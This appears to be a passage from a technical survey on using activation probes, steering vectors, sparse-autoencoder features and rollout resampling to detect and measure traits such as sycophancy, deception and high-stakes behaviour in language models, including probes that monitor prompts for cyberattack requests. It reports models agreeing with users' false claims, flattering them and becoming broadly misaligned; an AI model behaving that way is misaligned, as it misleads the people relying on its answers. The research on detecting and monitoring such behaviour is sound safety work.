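effect = (D steered − D without) / (D with − D without), where D = P(yes) − P(no)

"With" and "without" refer to unsteered transcripts that do and do not show the behaviour. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means it shifted the answer as much as a real example of the behaviour would. For the second measure, the model wrote 24 new replies under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each reply separate scores from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. The table gives results for selected directions, with the unsteered score first in the last two columns.

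| Test data and direction | Strength | Self-report effect | Judged behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, same kind; difference of means | +2 | 1.57 | 4.1 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 3.4 |
| High stakes, real conversations; difference of means | +2 | 1.34 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 6.2 → 3.9 |
| Deception, role-playing; difference of means | +2 | 0.35 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 6.3 → 4.1 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic; difference of means | +1 | −0.92 | 1.0 → 9.4 | 8.2 → 4.2 |
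| Sycophancy, arithmetic; difference of means | +2 | 0.40 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 8.2 → 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic; attention | +1 | 0.54 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 8.2 → 8.4 |

For high stakes and deception, the difference-of-means direction changed the self-report most, even though logistic regression usually detected those behaviours better on new data. For sycophancy, the attention direction affected the self-report most consistently. The logistic regression direction had little effect on either sycophancy test.

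The two measures often disagreed. In real conversations, steering made the model much more likely to call a low-stakes transcript high-stakes but hardly changed what it wrote. The attention direction made the model more likely to call a candid reply sycophantic, yet its own replies stayed candid. At +1, steering with the difference of means raised judged sycophancy sharply to 9.4 but moved the self-report away from sycophancy. This increase did not appear at weaker or stronger settings, and coherence had already halved at +1, so it is poor evidence of controlled steering. The researchers also did not check the judge against human raters.

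None of the steered examples were sycophantic before steering, so the experiment tested only whether steering can induce sycophancy. It did not test whether steering can remove sycophancy, which is what a developer would usually want.

### Short evidence in a long input

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how to detect a small signal in a very long text. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

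| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention weights | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, from a probe trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean failed because an attack request of a few sentences has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Attention can fail for the same reason. Suppose a request has 50 tokens, each with 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request gets 88% of the total weight in a prompt with 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.8% in one with 900,000.

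The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. In the earlier example with pure noise, a threshold of 4 would flag 0.6% of 200-token texts but nearly every text of 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, which probably explains why this maximum probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

Rolling means over ten tokens avoided most of both errors without long training examples. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but training took 22 times the resources. The rolling probe did worse on conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns, missing 26% of those attacks, compared with 63% for the mean.

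These probes detect a request, which is usually a small part of the prompt, rather than a trait of the model's reply. The results are most relevant to local faults, such as one manipulative paragraph in a long conversation. If a reply is faintly slanted throughout, a ten-token window would discard most of the evidence that the mean combines.

### When learned weights help

Attention pooling should in theory suit both kinds of trait, because it can learn to spread its weight across many tokens or concentrate it on a few. It does well when the test data resemble the training data. On a collection of ordinary classification tasks where this was the case, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, attention pooling narrowly beat mean-pooled logistic regression on high-stakes examples similar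 to the training data but lost to it on real conversations.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), attention had a much larger advantage. Probes predicted the final answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would give to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the extra flexibility of attention alone does not explain the result.

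Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a case in which attention did worse than the mean. They wanted probes that would work on several models, but different models' activations are not directly comparable. So they described each activation by its angles to the activations of 600 reference examples, called anchors. The probes predicted whether a safety model would label a reply unsafe.

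Bakker and Louizos found that attention did worse than the mean on both of their datasets. On BeaverTails, the gap was largest for long replies. Unsafe replies were rare, so the probe had few examples for learning which tokens matter. Giving the rare class more weight in training helped but did not close the gap. With ordinary activations, attention and the mean performed about equally, so the problem comes from combining attention with anchors. Bakker and Louizos do not identify the cause.

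A probe with learned weights can also give too much weight to the wrong words. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they removed "emergency". In a request involving a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high-stakes score, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

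Taking the maximum across tokens may be enough to detect errors confined to a few words. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that maximum pooling beat the mean for hallucination detection in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on the question-answering benchmarks. That method takes the maximum of each learned feature and trains the classifier on the result. Taking a maximum only after fitting is riskier. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in every reported case when the researchers applied it to all tokens and took the maximum. A direction that separates activations at the end of a text may not separate them well in the middle.

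### Testing for a diffuse trait

Researchers may want to know how much of a reply is hedging or flattery, and the pooling rule that best detects a trait may not be the best for measuring its extent. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this with environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. No single pooling rule was best at classifying individual sentences. The researchers then built ten-sentence paragraphs containing different numbers of sentences about a topic. Across four models and three topics, the rank correlation between a paragraph's score and its number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean pooling, and 0.61 to 0.89 for the rule that had classified single sentences best on validation data.

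A similar test for sycophancy could vary the number and position of flattering sentences in long replies while holding topic and length constant. A probe that works only at the last token of a template should fail when the flattery appears elsewhere. The same design could measure the amount of hedging in a reply, but not whether it is excessive.

The test should compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words, to show whether using the activations improves accuracy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) made this comparison for sentences in the reasoning of models that were giving in to a user's wrong suggestion. The probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate than the text classifier on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but 8.7 points less accurate on Falcon-H1R.

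A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy may work less well on another, and the size of the drop depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy lost 0.22 to 0.30 in AUROC when tested on the other kind in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy and deception probes transferred better between datasets when the researchers first reduced the activations to a few directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas.

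## Whether one named trait is one thing inside the model

A judge model can use a single sycophancy score for false agreement, unearned praise and withheld criticism. The model that wrote the reply may represent these behaviours in one way or in several. If they share one direction in the activations, one probe could detect all three and one steering vector could reduce them. Otherwise, a developer who reduces false agreement may not reduce unearned praise.

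### Angles, transfer and side effects

To compare two behaviours, researchers can measure the angle between their directions, w₁ and w₂, using its cosine:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is usually between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore small, but unlikely to be due to chance.

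Researchers can also train a probe on one behaviour and test it on the other. If it works equally well on both, the activations for the two behaviours share something, though it may be as trivial as the length of the replies. Researchers can also steer with one behaviour's direction and measure the other behaviour, which shows whether the direction affects what the model writes. This test can mislead if the other behaviour was already too rare to become rarer.

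### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether these three behaviours have separate directions. They used nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of short factual statements about cities, Spanish words, the sizes of numbers and general knowledge. In each, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. Some replies without praise contained lukewarm remarks such as "That's a passable question", so a direction for praise had to reflect more than whether the reply included a remark.

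The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour at each layer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The activations in those layers separated agreement from disagreement, but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. The two directions then diverged to a cosine of 0.07 by layer 25. In layers 20 to 30, the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of agreement exceeded 0.97. The directions partly realigned from layer 30. Praise was detectable by layer 8, and its direction kept a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

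The researchers then steered three of the models. The table shows the change in the targeted behaviour, averaged across layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
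| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The averages include many layers where steering did little. Depending on the model and behaviour, steering at 11% to 63% of layers changed the target by at least 3 points and by at least three times the largest side effect.

The starting rates limit what this test could show. The unsteered models answered almost every question correctly, so sycophantic agreement began near 0% and genuine agreement began at its maximum of about 50% of all replies. Sycophantic agreement could therefore hardly fall when the researchers suppressed genuine agreement. They also measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, so the praise results don't cover whole replies.

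Two more general features could also produce the separation. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts the activations by u and disagreeing by −u, while a correct answer shifts them by v and an incorrect one by −v, with u and v at right angles. If the four kinds of reply in the Bishkek table are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to u − v, and the direction for genuine agreement to u + v. Their cosine is

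cos θ = (|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

In early layers, where the activations may hold little information about whether the answer is correct, |v| is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. When |v| reaches 93% of |u|, the cosine is 0.07, the value at layer 25. The same two features would make steering selective, because adding u − v pushes the model towards both agreement and incorrect answers. Both pushes favour the user's answer if the user is wrong, but they cancel if the user is right.

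The experiments therefore don't show that the model has a dedicated representation of sycophantic agreement. The model may instead combine representations of agreement and falsehood that it also uses for other purposes. In either case, it represents praise separately from sycophantic agreement.

Steering had much less effect on harder questions. On 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this by about a tenth, to 45.3%, though a much larger drop was possible. It changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. In free-form conversations over several turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on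 how often the model changed its position.

A steering direction computed from all agreement, sycophantic or not, can also suppress honest agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed such a direction from cases of agreement and disagreement in Llama-3-8B, then tested it on both sides of 25 topics. On seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, the model usually agreed with whichever view the user stated. Steering cut this agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan did not contrast sycophantic with factual agreement when computing the direction, so the result doesn't contradict the more selective steering described above.

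### Facts, opinions and social motives

Sycophantic agreement may divide further. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compares two ways a model can give in when a user pushes back. It can stop correcting a false claim (factual sycophancy), or it can drop a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion (opinion sycophancy). In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered both behaviours about equally well.

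The same test found almost a single direction in one model but two in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine between the factual and opinion directions was −0.11. Over the range of strengths tested, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19. The opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. Setting the strengths of the two directions separately also worked better than using one combined direction, reducing the lowest rate of opinion sycophancy from 14% to 7% and that of factual sycophancy from 11% to 9%.

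Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided agreement by social motive instead. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, with instructions to play a person who was warm and accommodating, ingratiating, conflict-avoiding or neutral. They then subtracted the neutral activations for each situation to isolate each persona's effect. The three personas shared one dominant axis and differed along directions that accounted for less of the variation. This axis could explain why a single "sycophancy vector" can affect several kinds of agreement.

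Probes distinguished the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards, whereas a judge model that saw only the replies sorted 57.8% of them correctly into five classes. The perfect score is weak evidence for three kinds of sycophancy, because a probe could detect which instructions the model had received. When the situations alone suggested the motive, probes were 96.7% accurate, but they could have relied on the wording of the situations. Probes trained with one method and tested with the other reached 81.7% after a correction for an overall shift in the activations, so the instructions don't fully explain the probes' accuracy.

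Adding eight of the ingratiating persona's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. Removing them from an ingratiating run had very little effect, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the persona-specific directions could turn one kind of agreement into another.

### Sycophancy in a few components

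Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model where a change affects sycophancy most. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a question, objected with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and recorded whether it abandoned a correct answer. Probes detected this behavior almost everywhere in Gemma-3-4B, with 99.6% accuracy on the activations at layer 15, but steering worked best in a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers.

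| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe direction in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the layer's other small network | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the layer's full activation vector | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 164 questions. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of its 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's drop, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much more convincing. In Llama, steering the full activation vector worked no better than steering a random direction in the heads, so a property can be hard to change even where it is easy to read.

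In *Belief Without Justification* (ICML 2026), Noël reports an even more local effect. A layer's small network multiplies activations by matrices of learned weights, which amplify some directions more than others. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the most amplified directions of a single matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. The edit failed in the eleventh, Mistral-7B. Strengthening those directions raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The results concern models that state a fact correctly and then disavow it when the user believes otherwise. They show that one matrix can control this behaviour, but not that praise or opinion sycophancy depends on the same matrix.

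A shared component also doesn't imply a shared direction, because one head can add different vectors for different inputs. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters by how much their output changed between pairs of prompts. In the typical model, about two thirds of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for distinguishing true from false statements. The directions for the two tasks had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. Sycophancy on matters of opinion used many of the same heads in the five models tested, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual sycophancy, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. Whether factual and opinion sycophancy appear to be the same therefore depends on whether researchers compare heads or directions.

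### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the examples that define the sycophancy direction. Pandey contrasted prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, regardless of whether the model agreed. That direction could represent that the user's claim is false, which would explain why it resembles the direction for false statements. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, so these heads seem to make the model less likely to agree with false claims.

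Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found heads with the opposite effect in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These heads carry the user's stated opinion, and removing them reduces sycophancy. A different set was responsible when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer. Both sets contribute to "sycophancy", but an experiment using only one kind of pressure would find only one of them.

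The timing of the measurement matters too. Genadi and colleagues used examples that included the model's second answer, and models that give in often begin by apologising, so a probe might detect the apology. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to predict whether a model would give in from the last token before its second answer. In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure had an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting whether the user had pushed back at all.

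These models are very small, and a larger one might represent the decision earlier or more clearly. But the pilot is a reason for caution across the whole literature, because with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, researchers can nearly always find a direction that separates their own data. They learn little about the behaviours by comparing two such directions.

### Describing a whole reply with sparse features

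The methods so far require researchers to choose the behaviours first. Researchers can use the features of a sparse autoencoder to search for differences that nobody has named. Another model labels each feature from examples of text that activates it. The features are token-level, so researchers pool each feature's activations over a reply to describe the whole text.

As with probe scores, the pooling rule matters. If a feature for uncertainty has an activation of 2 at one token in the first reply and at ten tokens in the second, the maximum is 2 in both, but the sum is 2 in the first and 20 in the second.

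Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit that uses the maximum, described in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. The toolkit, first released in December 2025, passes each text through Llama 3.3 70B and takes the highest activation of each of about 65,000 features at the fiftieth layer. Llama only reads the text, so the text can come from another model, including a closed one. To compare two models, the toolkit calculates the share of each model's replies in which each feature is active and finds the features with the largest differences. A language model summarises these differences as hypotheses, and a judge model checks the hypotheses against the replies.

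On 1,000 chat prompts, the toolkit showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. It also showed that successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, increasingly mentioned trade-offs or criticisms. The method found larger differences than language models did when asked to compare the replies directly, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Its hypotheses were also more specific, describing acts such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models proposed broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning".

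Some features represent more than a topic. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, conventional text embeddings returned a passage about loops, while the sparse features returned a passage that repeated itself. Repetition can be detected from the text alone, but whether praise is earned depends on what is being praised. A feature labelled "praise", like a count of compliments, may therefore not distinguish earned from unearned praise.

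The labels can also be wrong. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, test each label by having a model predict from it alone how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. They keep features whose predicted and actual rankings correlate at 0.7 or higher. A classifier that used the maximum activations of these features detected AI-written text in an unfamiliar test set with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for one based on conventional style counts. The features that helped most described specific verbal habits, so pooled features can improve on hand-chosen counts and still describe style.

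### Ranking features by what they contribute

A feature can be more active in bad replies without helping to cause them. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI proposed a way to rank features by their likely effect in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They sample a bad and a good completion of the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributes to the probability of each completion.

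The direct method would set one feature to its average value, recompute the probability of the completion and repeat this for every feature. With around two million features, that would take far too much computation, so they use an approximation. For feature i at prompt token t, the attribution is

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient gₜ measures how the loss on the completion changes when aₜ changes slightly, and the loss is lower when the completion is more probable. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and its activity makes the completion more probable.

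Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along dᵢ, and the gradient along dᵢ is −0.20 for the bad completion and −0.05 for the good one. The attributions are 0.60 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.45, so the feature favours the bad completion. A feature that affected both completions equally would have a difference of 0, however active it was. The researchers average the difference over prompt tokens and pairs of completions. Because the loss covers the whole response, the method can link features at single tokens to a trait of that response. But it scores features only on the prompt, so it can miss features that become active only during the response.

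The researchers tried the method on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs of completions. They took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences, steered the model with each one, and graded the new replies. They also tested the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour.

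The top feature also ranked first in a second model, which had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Steering a sound model with the feature increased undesirable validation by 40% and misaligned replies by 53%. The words most closely associated with the feature include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Replies steered with it were aggressive and incendiary.

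This feature seems to represent an extreme tone that can lead to undesirable validation, rather than validation itself. It does affect behaviour, but a feature can influence a trait without being specific to it. Bohacek and colleagues' sparse features had a similar limitation, since they tracked flattery closely but false agreement hardly at all. Most features in these studies describe vocabulary, tone or particular verbal acts. To show that a feature represents sycophantic agreement, researchers would have to test it on all four combinations in the Bishkek table, as they would a probe.

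### Hedging and manipulation

The evidence on hedging is indirect. Jain and colleagues expected their conflict-avoiding persona to produce hedged, cautious deference. It was the hardest of the three personas to recognise from its replies, with the judge identifying it only 18.7% of the time. It was also the most diffuse inside the model, where eight directions reproduced only 40% of its effect on behaviour. Evasive hedging may therefore be harder to steer with a few directions than flattery is, but the persona combines hedging with deference and the study covers one model.

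The OpenAI models increasingly mention trade-offs, but this change in wording doesn't show whether they were uncertain. A test of a model's internals would need to separate hedges that match the model's confidence from similarly worded hedges that avoid an unwelcome answer.

The closest evidence on manipulation is about lying. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads when Pandey told the model to state a falsehood. But a reply can manipulate without stating anything false, as the hypothetical fitness assistant's does, and a direction for falsehood might miss it. Fear appeals, nagging and omissions also differ at least as much as praise and false agreement do, so researchers would need to test each tactic separately before treating "manipulation" as a single direction.

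## Finding when a response becomes committed to the behaviour

A judge model can label a finished reply as sycophantic, but the label doesn't show when the reply became committed to sycophancy. The model may have been certain to agree with the user from the start, or it may have been likely to disagree until the last sentence. To find out, researchers stop the reply at different points, have the model finish it many times from each point and compare the endings.

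### The expected score at each point

Suppose a reply y has n parts, such as tokens or sentences. Vₜ is the expected trait score of the finished reply, given the prompt x and the first t parts:

Vₜ = E[f(x, y) | x, y₁, …, yₜ]

Researchers estimate Vₜ by sampling complete continuations, called rollouts, from point t, then scoring each finished reply and taking the mean. V₀ is the model's average score on the prompt before it has written anything, and Vₙ is the score of the actual reply.

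The change Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ is the contribution of part t. Adding up the changes cancels every value except the first and the last:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = f(x, y) − V₀

The contributions therefore add up to the final score minus the score expected at the start. This divides a property of the whole reply among its parts without assuming that any single part has it.

Suppose the geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and f is 1 if the model ends up agreeing and 0 if it doesn't.

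| Latest sentence | V | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing written yet) | 0.20 | |
| "Thank you for the question, professor." | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "You have far more expertise in this than I do." | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| "Some sources do place Bishkek in Central Asia." | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| "But I agree with you that it is in Germany." | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The second sentence contributes 0.45 of the total 0.80, although it doesn't mention Bishkek. The last sentence contains the false claim but contributes less, because agreement was already likely by then.

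A contribution compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written at that point. If the model opens every reply to a professor with the same compliment, the compliment contributes 0, even if deleting it would prevent the sycophancy. Contributions therefore show when the outcome became more likely, which may not be at the most flattering sentence.

The same calculation works for traits that accumulate, such as hedging. Let f be the number of hedges in a reply, and suppose we expect the model to write one in the first sentence and five in the rest. If the first sentence contains two, and we now expect six more, V rises from 6 to 8. Half of that contribution comes from the extra hedge in the first sentence, and half from the increase in hedging that sentence leads us to expect later.

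### Noise and cost

When each rollout is scored 0 or 1, an estimate from N rollouts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V) / N). With 20 rollouts, this is at most 0.11, and the standard error of a difference between two such estimates is at most about 0.16. In the professor example, the contribution of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The contribution of −0.05 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the largest possible standard error of a difference to 0.05 would require 200 rollouts at every point.

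Neighbouring contributions also depend on the same estimate. If V₂ is 0.10 too high, the second contribution is 0.10 too large and the third is 0.10 too small, so noise can make a steady rise look like a jump followed by a fall.

Errors by the judge in the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, would instead shrink every measured difference by a quarter on average, so a true contribution of 0.45 would appear as about 0.34. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on all rollouts.

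Testing each sentence of a 20-sentence reply with 20 rollouts takes 400 rollouts in total. Because they start at different points in the reply, together they contain about as much new text as 200 full replies, and a judge may have to read all 400. Testing each token of a 400-token reply with 20 rollouts would take 8,000.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate, using a design that needs less compute. For each version of a résumé, it sampled 500 reasoning texts, ran only one rollout from each sentence and averaged the changes in outcome over groups of similar sentences. A single change has a standard error of up to 0.71, but the average of 500 independent changes has a standard error of about 0.03. These averages show how a kind of sentence, such as one calling the candidate overqualified, usually affects the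 decision, but not where a particular reply went wrong.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's replies at every token. At each position they tried the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 completions from each and recorded the final answers. Weighting the answers by their probability gave the equivalent of V for each possible answer. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in these values. The procedure took about a million tokens, or $2, per reply.

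In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the reply named Mia Sara as the actress born on that date. After that, almost every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other turning points were less obvious, such as an opening bracket in a sum about electricity use.

The researchers found at least one such abrupt change in 63% of replies to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of replies to general knowledge questions and 7% of short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings. In most replies without an abrupt change, across all tasks, the model had favoured one outcome from the start, so the low figure for stories isn't evidence of a gradual shift.

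Small samples can also exaggerate the importance of a few words. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, give an example in which a model considers a request it might refuse. The model complied in 70% of rollouts when its first sentence started with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it started with "Alright, so I need to". With ten rollouts each, the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 21 points, so it could be due to chance.

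### Sycophantic anchors

*Sycophantic Anchors* applies resampling to sycophantic agreement. The researchers tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. A suggestion such as "I think it's D" was rarely enough by itself to make the models agree, so the researchers put each question at the end of a conversation in which the user had shared a worry or a personal story. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time without this pressure.

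They sampled 20 rollouts from every sentence boundary in 509 conversations, more than 200,000 rollouts in total. The model had adopted the user's wrong answer in 101 conversations and had answered correctly in the other 408. They counted a sentence as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct rollouts by at least 0.50. If f is 1 for a wrong answer, this means Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ is at least 0.50. With 20 rollouts, noise alone would very rarely produce a change that large.

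In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model's reasoning favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, for four sentences. The fifth mentions the village and leans towards tidal waves. The researchers prompted for an answer after each sentence, and across the fifth the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it. After the sixth, they were about even, so the fifth sentence had not committed the model to the wrong answer.

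In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the sycophantic reasoning texts contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is more distributed. But the share of rollouts that are correct at the start could produce much of this gap. If 80% of replies to a prompt are correct, that share starts at 0.80, so it has to fall by 0.80 in a sycophantic text but rise by only 0.20 in a correct one. A correct text can then contain a rise of 0.50 only if the share has fallen first.

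The number of anchors is also hard to explain. The two percentages imply that about 141 texts contained a strong anchor, but the study reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about ten per text, in texts that average about 20 sentences. Accuracy can fall by half ten times only if it keeps recovering in between, yet the study reports only 360 equally strong moves towards the correct answer. The counts may contain an error, and the 87% and 13% may depend on the same labels.

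The researchers trained probes to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that had moved the model strongly towards the correct answer. They also compared the probes with a classifier that used weighted word counts, this time with a threshold of 0.20. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor (threshold 0.50) | Probe (threshold 0.20) | Word counts (threshold 0.20) |
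|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

The table shows that the two methods were within three points of each other in the Qwen models, whereas the gaps were large in Llama and Falcon. The labels at this threshold are noisy, because with 20 rollouts chance alone can produce a change of 0.20 in up to about a quarter of sentences. At a threshold of 0.50, the probes beat word counts by 5.1 points in the larger Qwen model and 3.1 in the smaller one. The activations therefore seem to add some information in three of the four models, but usually not much.

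Macar and colleagues found a more gradual effect in a model with 14 billion parameters. They chose 40 questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer more likely. For each question they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 rollouts from the first sentence of the reasoning, then 100 from the first two sentences, and so on. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose over the text without a large jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered its reasoning less.

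The two studies used different kinds of text. Macar and colleagues excluded any reasoning that mentioned the hint, so their sample could not include a sentence like the one about the grandmother's village. Openly deferring to the user may cause a sudden change, while the effect of selective reasoning builds up gradually. Both studies also scored a multiple-choice answer, which is much easier to trace to one sentence than tone or flattery is. A reply with a small compliment in every sentence may have no anchor.

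### What activations reveal before the reply

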